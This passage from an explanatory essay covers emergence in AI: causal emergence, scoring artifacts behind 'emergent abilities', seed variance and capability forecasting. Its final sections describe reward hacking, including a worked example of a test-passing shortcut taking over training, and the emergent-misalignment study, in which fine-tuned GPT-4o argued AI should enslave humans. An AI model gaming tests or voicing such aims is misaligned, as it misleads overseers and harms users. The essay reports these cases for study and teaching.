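If the experimenter picks each state a quarter of the time, all four are equally likely at the next step, so our uncertainty about the next state is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If we learn that the experimenter picked state 4, no uncertainty remains, so we gain 2 bits. If we learn that the choice was state 1, 2 or 3, three outcomes remain and our uncertainty is log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits, so we gain only 0.415 bits. The average gain is ¾ × 0.415 + ¼ × 2, or about 0.81 bits.

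Now we group states 1 to 3 together as A and rename state 4 as B. A always leads to A, and B always leads to B. An experimenter who picks A half the time and B half the time can predict exactly what will follow, so the effective information is 1 bit. This is more than the full description has, even though the full description completely determines the coarse one. Hoel compares this to sending messages down a noisy line. The first three states get scrambled if all four are used as signals, but a sender who uses only A and B can send one bit at a time without error.

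### The objection about weights

However, the experimenter put the system into state 4 a quarter of the time in the first calculation and half the time in the second. In the second, they divided the other half equally among states 1, 2 and 3, so each had a weight of 1/6. If we use these weights with the full description, the next state has an entropy of 3 × (1/6) × log₂ 6 + ½ × log₂ 2, or 1.79 bits. Knowing which state the experimenter chose reduces this to ½ × log₂ 3, or 0.79 bits. The difference is exactly 1 bit, the same as for the groups. If we instead apply the equal weights from the first calculation to the groups, the experimenter picks A three-quarters of the time and the groups have only 0.81 bits.

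| Weights of states 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Full description | Two groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| 1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Hoel's gain comes from comparing the top left figure with the bottom right one. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made this objection in 2017 in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)*, calling the gain a "normalization issue". He added that, with matching weights, knowing the exact state always helps a forecaster at least as much as knowing the group, because the state determines the group.

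Hoel had already written that a change of scale "warps" the experimenter's distribution, and he did not consider this a mistake. In *A primer on causal emergence*, his reply to Aaronson, he argues that experimenters should choose interventions suited to the scale they are studying. An electrician checks whether a switch controls a bulb by trying the switch up and down. The electrician would not weight the two positions by how many atomic arrangements correspond to each, but Hoel thinks Aaronson's proposal would require this.

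He is right about how people test switches, but that doesn't show that the full description leaves anything out. Anyone with the four-state table can work out from it what happens when an experimenter picks A and B equally often.

The search for the grouping with the most effective information has another weakness: it does not check that the groups evolve correctly on their own, as Israeli and Goldenfeld required of their automata. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) notes this criticism and describes later versions of the theory that also require the large-scale states to predict the small-scale ones to a set accuracy.

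In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, Hoel (2025) acknowledges the criticism of the uniform weights and no longer bases the theory on effective information. He also discards groupings whose behaviour is inconsistent with that of the underlying states. One of his new measures amounts to effective information divided by log₂ n, where n is the number of states in the description. In the four-state example, this measure rises from 0.41 to 1 when we group the states. It still rises with matching weights, from 0.41 to 0.81 if we weight the four states equally, or from 0.5 to 1 if we use the other set of weights.

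This gain therefore survives Aaronson's objection, but only because the coarse description has fewer states to divide by. The full description scores lower because it distinguishes between states 1, 2 and 3, which makes no difference to what happens next. This is a good reason to use the groups, but it doesn't give them any influence that the states lack. Comolatti and Hoel (2022), in *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation*, found similar gains with many other measures and several ways of weighting the interventions. The one exception was overall effective information with the states weighted by how often they occur.

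All these calculations start from a complete table of transitions. No one could write one out for a large language model, so researchers need a different kind of evidence to determine whether its abilities are emergent.

### Five conditions for language models

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, say what that evidence would be. They complain that AI researchers call an ability emergent when a benchmark score jumps, or when a model can do something that nobody explicitly trained it to do. In their view, the researchers must at least identify coarse-grained variables inside the network that explain the ability and allow us to ignore the individual weights. They consider the word appropriate when at least some of these conditions hold:

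- *Scaling.* Adding more parts of the same kind produces a new internal organisation that has a simpler description.
- *Criticality.* The system changes abruptly as some control variable, such as temperature, passes a particular value, and the new organisation needs a new description.
- *Compression.* The system forms a shortened internal representation and uses it to work more accurately or efficiently.
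- *Novel bases.* The system acquires a small "alphabet" of building blocks from which it can encode the regularities in its data.
- *Generalization.* Abilities that arose from one task also work on different ones.

A jump in a score is not enough to show emergence, because it may have a simple cause. For example, a program that lacks its final control loop does nothing, then works perfectly once the loop is added, but nobody would call that improvement emergent. Krakauer and colleagues say that double descent, in which a model's error on new data falls, rises and then falls again as the model gets larger, should not be called emergent either. Double descent can also occur in ordinary linear regression.

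They are more impressed by unfinished work in which Guth and Ménard found that the peak in the error coincides with a change in the statistical pattern of a network's weights. They also mention a language model whose loss fell suddenly just as it acquired a new internal representation of syntax. In both cases, researchers looked inside the network and found that it had reorganised.

Surprising us is also not enough to make a behaviour emergent. To judge which abilities should surprise us, we would need to know what the model could have learnt from its training data, and usually nobody does. A model that answers a hard question may have worked out the answer, or it may have been trained on something very similar. The more fully written language describes the world, the weaker the case for calling the model's knowledge emergent.

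Krakauer and colleagues connect this with a distinction between "knowledge-out" and "knowledge-in" systems. In knowledge-out systems, complex behaviour comes out of simple ingredients. Quartz, for example, produces a voltage when squeezed, a property that arises from many identical atoms following simple laws. Knowledge-in systems, such as brains, economies and language models, take in large amounts of structure from a complex environment and adjust their parts one by one. They can still have emergent properties. Evolution shaped birds, for example, but a flock avoids obstacles as a group because each bird keeps some distance from its neighbours, matches their direction and stays close to them. However, outward behaviour alone cannot establish emergence in a knowledge-in system, because training may have put the behaviour there piece by piece.

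Under this distinction, something learnt can still be emergent. Krakauer and colleagues count human intelligence as emergent, although people spend years learning from parents, teachers and books. They reserve the word "intelligence" for the ability to solve many problems with a few ideas and little effort, and think that language models, like a vast collection of calculators, have at best shown emergent *capabilities*. Their conditions are also less exact than Shalizi's definition, because they require only "some" of the five without saying how many or which.

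### Are neural networks like magnets and gases?

The philosopher Vladimír Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, thinks that neural networks are emergent in the same sense as complex systems in physics, chemistry and biology. Each artificial neuron does simple arithmetic, but a trained network can recognise a cat in a picture that was not in its training data. This ability belongs to the whole network, not to any one neuron or layer. Nobody can deduce the ability from a description of the neurons, or what each neuron does from the ability.

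Havlík suggests that Bedau's condition applies to training, because the only way to find out what a network will learn may be to train it, just as the only known way to learn the fate of an R pentomino was to run it. He also cites an experiment by Summers and Dinneen in which changing a single starting weight by about one part in ten billion could affect a network as much as choosing new values for all the starting weights.

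He criticises definitions of emergence that depend on scale as superficial. If engineers had only built large models, they would never have seen small ones fail, so no ability would count as emergent under these definitions, even though the abilities would have arisen inside the networks in the same way.

That is a good argument against defining emergence by jumps, and Krakauer and colleagues reject such definitions too. But Havlík's case for underivability rests mainly on the lack of a known method, and a better theory may yet provide the missing derivation, as one did for the chemical bond. The sensitivity to starting weights mostly limits the prediction of details. Engineers who train the same network from different seeds get different weights but usually similar accuracy.

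If an emergent property is one that the whole has and no part has alone, then Havlík is right about the cat recogniser. But a network that had only memorised its training pictures would also qualify, since its stored answers would be spread over many weights too. Krakauer and colleagues would exclude such a network because it has no compressed model of what cats look like. The difference matters to anyone who relies on a network, because one that has only memorised its training pictures will fail on new ones.

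The real disagreement is over whether such a compressed model is worth looking for. Havlík doubts that a mechanistic explanation is a satisfactory goal, given how complicated the networks are. Krakauer and colleagues want one, but admit that the search may disappoint. They quote researchers at the AI company Anthropic who found that a faithful description of a model's mechanisms apparently requires "an overwhelmingly large causal graph".

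### Othello-GPT

Researchers have searched for a compressed model most thoroughly in Othello-GPT, a small system that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained to predict the next move in games of Othello. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour, and a disc may change colour many times in one game.

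The model received only lists of squares in the order the players filled them, without the rules, the colours of the discs or a picture of the board. After training, nearly all the moves it predicted were legal. Li and colleagues also trained a version without any games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. It still predicted legal moves in those games, which it could not have done by looking up games in its training data.

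The position on the board is an exact coarse-graining of the list of moves. Many different orders of play lead to the same position, and from then on the order no longer matters. This is because the position and the player to move determine which moves are legal, and the chosen move determines the next position. But the model might still have done its task without using the position, by relying on statistics about which squares tend to follow which.

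Li and colleagues trained *probes*, small separate networks that took the model's internal activity and classified each square as empty, black or white. The probes classified most squares correctly. This alone proves little, because a powerful probe may compute the position itself from information the model has kept. So the researchers also altered the model's internal activity until the probe classified a disc as the opposite colour. The model then mostly predicted moves that would be legal on the altered board.

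Simple probes, which only take weighted sums of the network's activity, had done badly at telling black discs from white. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that such probes work well when they instead distinguish the discs of the player about to move from the opponent's. The network did encode the position in a simple form, but the first researchers had probed for the wrong categories.

Krakauer and colleagues consider Othello-GPT a possible case of emergence through compression. Scaling played no part in it, since nobody compared small models with large ones to find the internal representation of the board. Krakauer and colleagues call this representation causally relevant, but they also say there was only weak evidence that it was responsible for the model's legal moves. This seems too harsh, because Li and colleagues changed the model's predictions by altering the representation. However,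 their experiment shows only that the representation *can* control the predictions, and the model might ordinarily use other information as well.

A more serious objection is that the model may work out the position without a general rule. A person needs only one rule for flipping discs, which applies in all eight directions from any square. In 2024, researchers who examined the model's neurons concluded that it probably has no such rule. They found a "bag of heuristics", many separate rules that each cover a small part of the board. One of these might register that a particular disc has changed colour whenever the last move was on a certain square and certain neighbouring squares are occupied.

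If they are right, the model has a compressed variable, the position, but calculates it in a very uncompressed way. Someone who knows about this variable can predict the model's moves in ordinary games. They should also expect mistakes in unusual positions that no rule covers, but would have to check the rules one by one to identify those positions. An ability that falls short of the conditions for emergence may therefore be harder to predict than one that meets them.

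In 2025, Keyon Vafa and colleagues took a model that predicts legal Othello moves and trained it further to output the whole board. It often got some of the discs wrong, but the incorrect boards tended to allow the same next moves as the real ones. The model had kept the part of the position that it needed for its task. A model can therefore predict legal moves almost perfectly with a partly mistaken picture of the board, and checking only its moves would not reveal the mistakes.

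## Do new abilities appear suddenly as AI models grow?

Most AI researchers who write about emergence use the word for a jump in a test score, which Krakauer and colleagues do not accept as evidence of emergence. These researchers call an ability *emergent* if small models lack it, large models have it, and nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the small ones. Developers care about this because they test small models before paying to train a large one. If abilities improve gradually, those tests roughly predict what the large model will do, but if abilities appear suddenly, a developer might discover only after training that a model can, for example, break into computer networks.

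### The first reports

The best-known example is arithmetic. In 2020 OpenAI trained several sizes of a language model called GPT-3. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, report that the versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1 per cent of the time. The version with 13 billion parameters was right 8 per cent of the time, and the one with 175 billion 80 per cent.

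They give two similar cases. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions about 57 subjects, guessing scores 25 per cent. Every version of DeepMind's Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30 per cent, but the version with 280 billion scored 60 per cent. Google's program-writing models barely improved as they grew a hundredfold, but then doubling their size, from 68 to 138 billion parameters, raised the share of their programs that worked from 6 to 13 per cent.

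Meanwhile, the loss fell smoothly. It follows a power law, so each doubling of model size lowers it by about the same percentage, as long as developers increase the data and computing power to match. Ganguli and colleagues compare the overall loss to a seasonal weather average, and a specific ability to the weather on a single day, which is harder to forecast. Any one task makes up a tiny part of the text that a model learns to predict, so the model can improve enormously at that task without visibly changing the overall loss. The smooth curve gives companies the confidence to invest in a larger model, but they can't use it to predict what the model will be able to do.

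Later that year, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) listed dozens of emergent abilities. Typically, scores stay at the level of guessing across a wide range of model sizes, then rise well above it. The rise came at sizes from 40 million parameters, for a technique that helps models add eight-digit numbers, to 540 billion, for a test called Word in Context.

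Word in Context is a benchmark that tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the reason. Google's PaLM, which was about three times as large, later beat guessing without the architectural changes they had proposed. The largest GPT-3 model's failure was therefore poor evidence that a larger model of the same kind would also fail.

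The same ability can also appear at different sizes in different models. On 14 tasks where GPT-3 and Google's 137-billion-parameter LaMDA did about as well as guessing, a version of Google's PaLM with only 62 billion parameters did better, perhaps because Google had trained it on better data. Training models to follow instructions at first seemed to help only those with at least 68 billion parameters, but another team soon got similar results with 11 billion.

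### All-or-nothing scores

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the jumps mostly come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. Under the usual scoring, the model earns a point only if all five digits are right, which happens with probability p⁵. The model therefore gets 3 per cent of the sums right if p is 0.5, 59 per cent if p is 0.9, and 95 per cent if p is 0.99.

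Schaeffer and colleagues connect p with the size of the model through the loss. The loss on a digit is the natural logarithm of 1/p, and they assume that it falls as a power law. The table below uses invented numbers, in which the loss halves each time the model becomes ten times larger:

| Parameters | Loss per digit | Chance that a digit is right | Average number of wrong digits | Chance that all five are right |
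|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1.6 | 20% | 4.0 | 0.03% |
| 1 billion | 0.8 | 45% | 2.8 | 2% |
| 10 billion | 0.4 | 67% | 1.6 | 14% |
| 100 billion | 0.2 | 82% | 0.9 | 37% |
| 1 trillion | 0.1 | 90% | 0.5 | 61% |

The number of wrong digits falls steadily from the first row to the last. But someone who saw only the final column would think the models barely improved below 10 billion parameters. The smallest model gets only about one sum in 3,000 right, so it would probably score zero on a test of 100 sums.

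We can apply the same arithmetic in reverse to GPT-3's results. If each answer consists of three independent digits, success rates of 1, 8 and 80 per cent correspond to getting 22, 43 and 93 per cent of the digits right. An eightyfold improvement in whole answers is then a fourfold improvement in digits, which is still fast but looks much less sudden. These figures are only rough because, as Schaeffer and colleagues admit, digits are not really independent.

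They tested their explanation by asking four GPT-3 models to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. With all-or-nothing scoring, accuracy on the longer answers jumped suddenly as the models grew. When they scored the same answers by *edit distance*, roughly the number of digits someone would have to insert, delete or change to correct them, the scores improved smoothly. With more test questions, they found that even the smallest model did better than chance. Gaps between model sizes also make progress look sudden. The two largest models had 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, so any change between those sizes appears as a single step.

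Schaeffer and colleagues examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks from which many of the reported emergent abilities came. Over 92 per cent of these abilities appeared under just two scores, exact match and multiple-choice grade. That figure alone is weak evidence that the scores caused the jumps, because it would also be high if most of the tasks used those two scores. For a better test, they kept the tasks and the model, LaMDA, fixed and changed only the score. When they replaced the multiple-choice grade with a score based on the probability the model gave to each option, the jumps disappeared. They also produced new "emergent abilities" in ordinary image-processing networks by choosing a strict enough score.

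Multiple-choice grading also creates a jump on a single question, because the model earns a point only if it gives the right option the highest probability. If the right option's probability rises slowly from 20 to 30 per cent while the best wrong option stays at 28, the grade changes from 0 to 1 when the right option passes 28. But the average over hundreds of questions will jump only if the right option takes the lead on many of them at about the same model size, and the scoring rule does not explain why that would happen.

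### What the scoring argument leaves open

Wei and colleagues anticipated much of this in their original paper, warning that exact-match scoring "may disguise compounding incremental improvements as emergence". They also measured the loss on the correct answers for six tasks and found that it improved even in small models whose scores had not yet risen. However, they could not use this to predict the model size at which scores would start to rise. The two groups disagree more about how the data can be used for forecasting than about the data itself.

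Users often need an answer that is entirely correct. Wei told Quanta Magazine, in *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, that only the right answer matters for abilities like arithmetic. An accountant, for example, can't use a total with four correct digits out of five. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, makes the same point about all-or-nothing scores in general.

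The point matters even more for agents, whose tasks may take many steps. Suppose an agent must take 100 steps in a row without a mistake. If it gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, it will finish the task 37 per cent of the time. If it improves to 99.9 per cent, it will finish 90 per cent of the time. Someone who measured single steps would see a tiny improvement, while someone who wanted the task done would see an unreliable agent become a fairly reliable one. (A real agent can sometimes notice and correct its mistakes, which makes the calculation less severe.)

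The scoring argument does offer a way to predict such changes, which is to measure how well a model does each step of a task and calculate from that how well it will do the whole task. But as CSET points out, researchers devised the smoother scores only after they had seen the jumps. A sum is easy to divide into digits, but it is much harder to find a smoothly improving quantity that we could use to predict when a model will become useful to someone planning a biological attack. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that the abilities are "still unpredictable" because the Stanford paper doesn't explain how to tell in advance which scores will jump, or when.

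Schaeffer also told Stanford HAI, an AI institute at his university, that there is no evidence that "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts". His experiments do not support this broader conclusion. They show that an ability can arrive gradually, but such an ability may still belong to the whole network and not to any single neuron, just as temperature belongs to a gas and not to any one molecule.

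Alex Tamkin, a researcher at Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that the choice of score explains some jumps, but that others remain even when the task has a single step or the score is continuous. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 book-length study, recommends checking any claimed jump under different scores, on different subsets of the questions, with different prompts, and against evidence about the mechanism inside the model. Changing the random seed is another useful check.

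### Chance differences between training runs

Most graphs of emergent abilities show one training run at each size, because training a large model many times costs too much. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) instead trained small models many times, using 200 random seeds for each size in one experiment. They trained those models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, with hints marking each digit's position, then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

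At many model sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, one that handled the longer numbers well and one that failed, although only the random seed differed. As the models grew, the share of runs that scored above 20 per cent and the average score of those runs both rose mostly gradually. But the most common score jumped at a certain size.

Gradually changing odds can look like a threshold. Suppose 10 per cent of training runs succeed at one model size, 40 per cent at the next and 90 per cent at the largest. A laboratory that trains one model of each size has a 49 per cent chance of seeing two failures followed by a success (0.9 × 0.6 × 0.9). It would then probably report that the ability emerges at the largest size. Another laboratory using the same data and program might report that it emerges at the middle size.

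All-or-nothing scoring could have created the clusters, so Zhao and colleagues also used a continuous score, the loss on whichever digit the model predicted worst. The clusters remained, which is strong evidence against the idea that a smoother score always reveals smooth progress.

The addition experiment also contained a real threshold. Single-layer models never managed to add the longer numbers, however wide the researchers made them. Highly successful runs suddenly appeared once the models had three layers. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes another such limit, a retrieval task that a model cannot solve without enough layers, and presents it as a counterexample to the scoring argument. But in the addition experiment, some runs succeeded at model sizes well below those at which most runs did. A laboratory that trains only one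 model of each size may therefore greatly overestimate how large a model has to be to succeed.

For a test closer to ordinary language models, Zhao and colleagues replaced the last attention layer and the output layer of the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 with random values, then retrained the whole model on news text mixed with MMLU questions. They repeated this 80 times for each mixture. When MMLU made up 10 per cent of the data, one cluster of models scored close to zero and the other scored 25 per cent or more. A score far below chance means that the models had not learnt to reply with one of the permitted options. The 1.5-billion-parameter version learnt to do so in every run.

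This experiment differs from training a new model because most of the network kept what it had learnt before. The models were relearning a skill, and much of that skill was a matter of format. Still, the two clusters appeared in a model that had learnt from real text, and they again remained under a continuous score.

In a grammar experiment, Zhao and colleagues found that larger models applied rules more consistently, but nobody could tell from a model's size which rule it would follow. English speakers turn "The unicorn that can sing does move" into a question by moving the main auxiliary verb, which gives "Does the unicorn that can sing move?" A model might instead learn to move the first auxiliary, which works on simpler sentences but here gives "Can the unicorn that sing does move?" Models with three layers mostly scored about 70 per cent on such sentences, so they applied neither rule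 consistently. Most models with six layers scored 100 per cent, but some scored 0 because they consistently moved the first auxiliary.

### Attention patterns

A jump across model sizes is also different from a jump during the training of one model. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) connects the two. It uses Pythia, a set of language models whose developers saved copies, called *checkpoints*, throughout training. It covers five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each.

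Pythia models are *transformers*, like most large language models. A transformer divides text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and uses components called *attention heads* to move information between them. For each token, a head assigns weights to that token and the earlier ones, and collects more information from those with larger weights. These weights form the head's *attention pattern* for the text. Early in training, a head typically spreads its weight almost evenly, but a useful pattern is often *sparse*, with most of the weight on a few tokens.

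One task was to continue a repeated sequence. The model received a sequence that began with 1 and ended with 8 and 9, then the same sequence again up to 8, and had to predict the 9. Two kinds of attention heads can do this together. A *previous-token head* passes information about each token to the next one, so the first 9 carries the information that an 8 came before it. At the second 8, a *copy head* finds the token that carries this information, which is the first 9, and copies it. Neither head is much use for this task without the other, which may be part of why the ability arrives suddenly.

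Some of the smaller models acquired the ability and others never did, depending on the random seed. All the models with 160 or 410 million parameters acquired it, though at different points in training, and the larger ones acquired it earlier on average. This explains how a sudden change during training can become a jump between model sizes. If the large model gets enough training to acquire the ability and the small one doesn't, only the large one has it at the end.

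Baherwani and colleagues also tracked the probability that a model gave to the correct token. This score is continuous, but it too stayed very low and then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. At the same time, the attention patterns of the relevant heads changed from nearly even to sparse.

To test whether the patterns caused the ability, the researchers recorded the attention patterns of the first checkpoint that had it. They then ran the checkpoint just before it on the same text, but forced some of its heads to use the later patterns. Changing the 16 most influential heads recovered most of the missing performance, so the patterns were what the earlier model lacked. The two checkpoints were usually only 1,000 training steps apart, out of 143,000, so the earlier model had presumably already learned everything else the task required. The experiment therefore does not show that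 the patterns were the only thing the model had to learn.

The researchers checked this mechanism on problems where they knew the correct pattern. In one, a model predicted rows of cellular automata, in which each cell depends on three neighbouring cells in the previous row, as in Israeli and Goldenfeld's experiment. With short rows, the loss fell smoothly. With longer rows, it stayed on a plateau and then dropped suddenly, and with 512 cells the model learnt nothing in 10,000 steps. The rules were no more complicated for longer rows, but the model had to find the right three cells among many more. When the researchers pushed its attention towards those cells, the plateau almost disappeared.

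These results may explain how abilities can appear suddenly while loss falls smoothly. Baherwani and colleagues support an earlier hypothesis that a model learns many small skills, each abruptly but at different times. Thousands of small drops in loss add up to what looks like a smooth curve. They caution that their language models had fewer than a billion parameters and that the tasks were elementary, so larger models may acquire more sophisticated abilities differently.

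Other reports of sudden change during training are weaker. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) trained a model with 3.6 million parameters to write Shakespeare letter by letter. They found an abrupt shift in its vocabulary, although its loss curve showed nothing unusual. But they trained only one model, and one of their measures was the number of correct words. Schaeffer's argument applies to that measure too, because a word is correct only if all its letters are.

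### Forecasting an ability

Since the loss is predictable, one way to forecast an ability is to find out how it depends on the loss. Wei and colleagues plotted the MMLU scores of two model families against how well each model predicted Wikipedia text, instead of against its size. The graph looked much the same, with scores improving little at first and then rising rapidly. Someone with only the weaker models' scores would still not know where the rise begins.

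Splitting a task into parts, as with the digits, may help when the parts improve smoothly. But if the results vary with the seed, the forecaster needs to estimate both the probability that a run succeeds and the score it will get if it does. In the Qwen experiment, the loss on general text formed a single cluster, while the MMLU results formed two. The general loss therefore seems a poor guide to whether a particular run will succeed.

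Another method is to train small models further on the task itself. Zhao and colleagues report that Snell and colleagues did this in 2024 and found that some abilities then emerged at smaller sizes. This suggests that the smaller models were large enough to learn the ability but had seen too few examples of it in ordinary training. A developer could use such a test as a warning. If a small model learns a dangerous task after a little extra training, a somewhat larger one may learn it without any. The test alone does not show how large that model would have to be, and the size could change with the training data.

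Researchers can also look for warning signs inside a network while it trains. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tried to predict when a model would learn to continue repeated sequences. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, changing only the seed. The models learned to do this between steps 5,650 and 7,400. In every run, a previous-token head formed before the ability appeared, with a median gap of 975 steps, or about 15 per cent of the training.

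Howe used 15 of the runs to set the margin of error and then made a forecast for each of the other 15. Each forecast was a window about 300 steps wide, and the ability appeared inside it all 15 times. Without the warning sign, the window would have had to be about six times as wide, at 1,750 steps, to cover all 30 runs. A rule based on the loss put the runs in order equally well, but its median warning came only 50 steps ahead, when the change was already under way.

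A warning sign must also not appear when the ability isn't going to develop. Howe trained 15 models that could not acquire the ability, ten on text without repetition and five with only one layer, and found no false alarms. But in a language designed to cause false alarms, where looking at the previous token was useful even without repetition, the head formed in all ten models that could not acquire the ability. Howe eliminated these false alarms by also requiring a slight improvement at copying before the alarm went off.

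The fixed delay was also unreliable, because halving the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, more than doubled it. Howe found that a ratio worked better, and that the ability appeared at about 1.19 times the step number at which the alarm went off. This rule then held in five new runs at a learning rate Howe had not used before.

This is a preprint by a single author about one ability in small models. The method also needs a known precursor, and Howe acknowledges that most abilities of concern do not have one. Researchers would first have to discover what forms inside a network before it learns, say, to exploit software, and then show that the same thing doesn't form for harmless reasons. A company also usually trains its largest model only once, so it has no runs with other seeds to set the margin of error and no blocked runs to measure false alarms.

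All of these methods also require someone to name the ability in advance. Ganguli and colleagues describe how the makers of the game AI Dungeon adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing. Players found that with the right inputs they could get it to discuss any subject, because the adapted model still had GPT-3's other abilities. CSET notes that asking a model to "think step by step" can make it much better at mathematics without further training. A test run before anyone had tried that instruction would have underestimated the model.

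## What can one AI system acquire from its environment that nobody specified?

Forecasters who watch a network for early signs of copying or addition have already decided what to look for, but developers also find behaviour that nobody thought to test for. This behaviour often comes from the tasks the system practised on, the text it has just read, or the other systems it interacts with, rather than from the program itself.

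An environment can shape an AI system in three ways. *Training* changes the parameters, and the change lasts until someone trains the system again. *Use* adds to the model's *context* without changing the parameters. The context is the text the model works from when it produces the next word, including the user's messages, the model's earlier replies and the results of any tools it has used. *Other agents* shape a system through their responses, which matters most where many agents interact.

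### Is a deployed model always learning from its users?

A chatbot usually doesn't learn from its conversations with users, if learning means a change in its parameters. A company trains a model, then runs many identical copies of it with the parameters fixed. A user who corrects a mistake may see it again an hour later in a new conversation, because the correction was only in the context of the old one.

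The belief is partly true. The correction does work within a conversation, because the model's later replies depend on it. Some products also have a memory, typically notes about the user that a program inserts into the context of later conversations. Developers may also collect conversations and train a later version on them. In that case users do affect the parameters, but only after a delay and only through the conversations the developer selects.

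How to stop an unwanted behaviour depends on where it comes from. Behaviour that comes from the context ends when the user starts a new conversation, and behaviour that comes from stored notes ends when someone deletes the notes. Behaviour trained into the parameters can appear in every copy of the model until the developer changes them.

### How a reward produces behaviour that nobody asked for

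In reinforcement learning, the designer specifies a score and leaves the system to find the behaviour. Training repeats three steps, often millions of times:

1. The system acts. Its choices are partly random, so it tries many things.
2. A program scores the result according to the rule the designer wrote.
3. Training changes the parameters so that the actions that led to high scores become more likely.

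None of these steps checks whether the designer had the successful behaviour in mind. Suppose a system earns a reward whenever its code passes a set of tests. Honest attempts pass 30 per cent of the time. There is also a shortcut that always passes without solving the problem, but at first the system takes it only once in 1,000 attempts. As a simple model of training, suppose each round multiplies the share of each method by its success rate, then rescales the shares so that they add up to 100 per cent:

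| Rounds of training | Attempts that use the shortcut | Attempts that pass the tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 4% | 33% |
| 6 | 58% | 71% |
| 10 | 99% | nearly 100% |

Someone who watched only the last column would think that the system was learning to program. (Real algorithms adjust parameters instead of multiplying shares, but they favour whatever scores better in much the same way.)

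Training can reinforce the shortcut only if the system tries it. To foresee the outcome, a designer would therefore have to know both that a better-scoring shortcut exists and that the search will find it. Long training makes even a rare shortcut likely to be found. If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the shortcut, it has a 63 per cent chance of turning up at least once in a million attempts and is almost certain to turn up in ten million.

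When a system scores well in a way its designers did not intend, researchers call it *specification gaming* or *reward hacking*. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) traces it to Goodhart's law, the principle that an imperfect measure of a goal stops tracking that goal when someone optimises the measure hard enough. This general kind of failure is therefore predictable.

### Hide-and-seek

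The best-known demonstration of unplanned behaviour from a simple reward is a game of hide-and-seek. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) put one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated arena with boxes, ramps and walls. The agents could grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object could unlock it. For the first 40 per cent of each game, the seekers could not move and nobody scored. After that, the hiders gained a point whenever all of them were out of sight and lost one otherwise, and the seekers scored the opposite. Agents also lost points for straying too far outside the play area, but they earned no points for touching a box or a ramp.

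The agents started with no strategy and played against one another. Six strategies appeared in order:

1. The seekers chased and the hiders ran away.
2. After about 25 million games, the hiders built shelters out of boxes and locked them.
3. After another 75 million, the seekers used ramps to climb into the shelters.
4. Ten million games later, the hiders moved the ramps to the edge of the arena and locked them there before building.
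5. After 380 million games in total, the seekers took a box to a locked ramp, climbed onto the box and rode it to the shelter.
6. The hiders locked every box before building their shelter.

The fifth strategy, "box surfing", was possible because the simulation let an agent apply a force to itself whether or not it was standing on the ground. If an agent grabbed the box beneath it and pushed itself along, the box moved with it. The programmers had written this rule but had not worked out that it let a seeker ride over a wall.

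Quanta Magazine reports that Baker and colleagues had predicted the hiding, chasing and fort-building. They thought locking the ramps would be the last strategy, and Bowen Baker told Inverse that box surfing probably surprised them most. Some agents also found they could remove the ramps entirely by pushing them through the outer walls at certain angles.

So nobody foresaw box surfing in detail, but engineers at OpenAI, where most of the team worked, could have expected some trick of this sort. OpenAI writes in its own account that agents quite often exploit the environment or the physics engine in unintended ways. Box surfing also wasn't obviously unwanted, because a seeker on a box did find the hiders, as the reward required. Pushing a ramp out of the arena is closer to what people usually mean by gaming a specification, because it relies on a fault in the simulated walls.

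Baker and colleagues plot the same progression for three training runs with different seeds, so another laboratory that had read their paper could have predicted box surfing in some detail. A smaller experiment would have been a poor guide to the full one, though. The agents never reached the fourth strategy when the researchers cut the experience behind each parameter update to a quarter of the usual amount or less, and fewer strategies appeared when the arenas were less varied.

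### Emergent misalignment

The unexpected strategies in hide-and-seek served the goal that the reward measured. More puzzlingly, training can also change behaviour in situations unrelated to the training task. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) started with GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI had already trained to be a helpful assistant. They *fine-tuned* it (trained it further on a small, specialised set of examples) to write insecure code without telling the user. The model then began to give malicious advice and to argue that AI should enslave humans.

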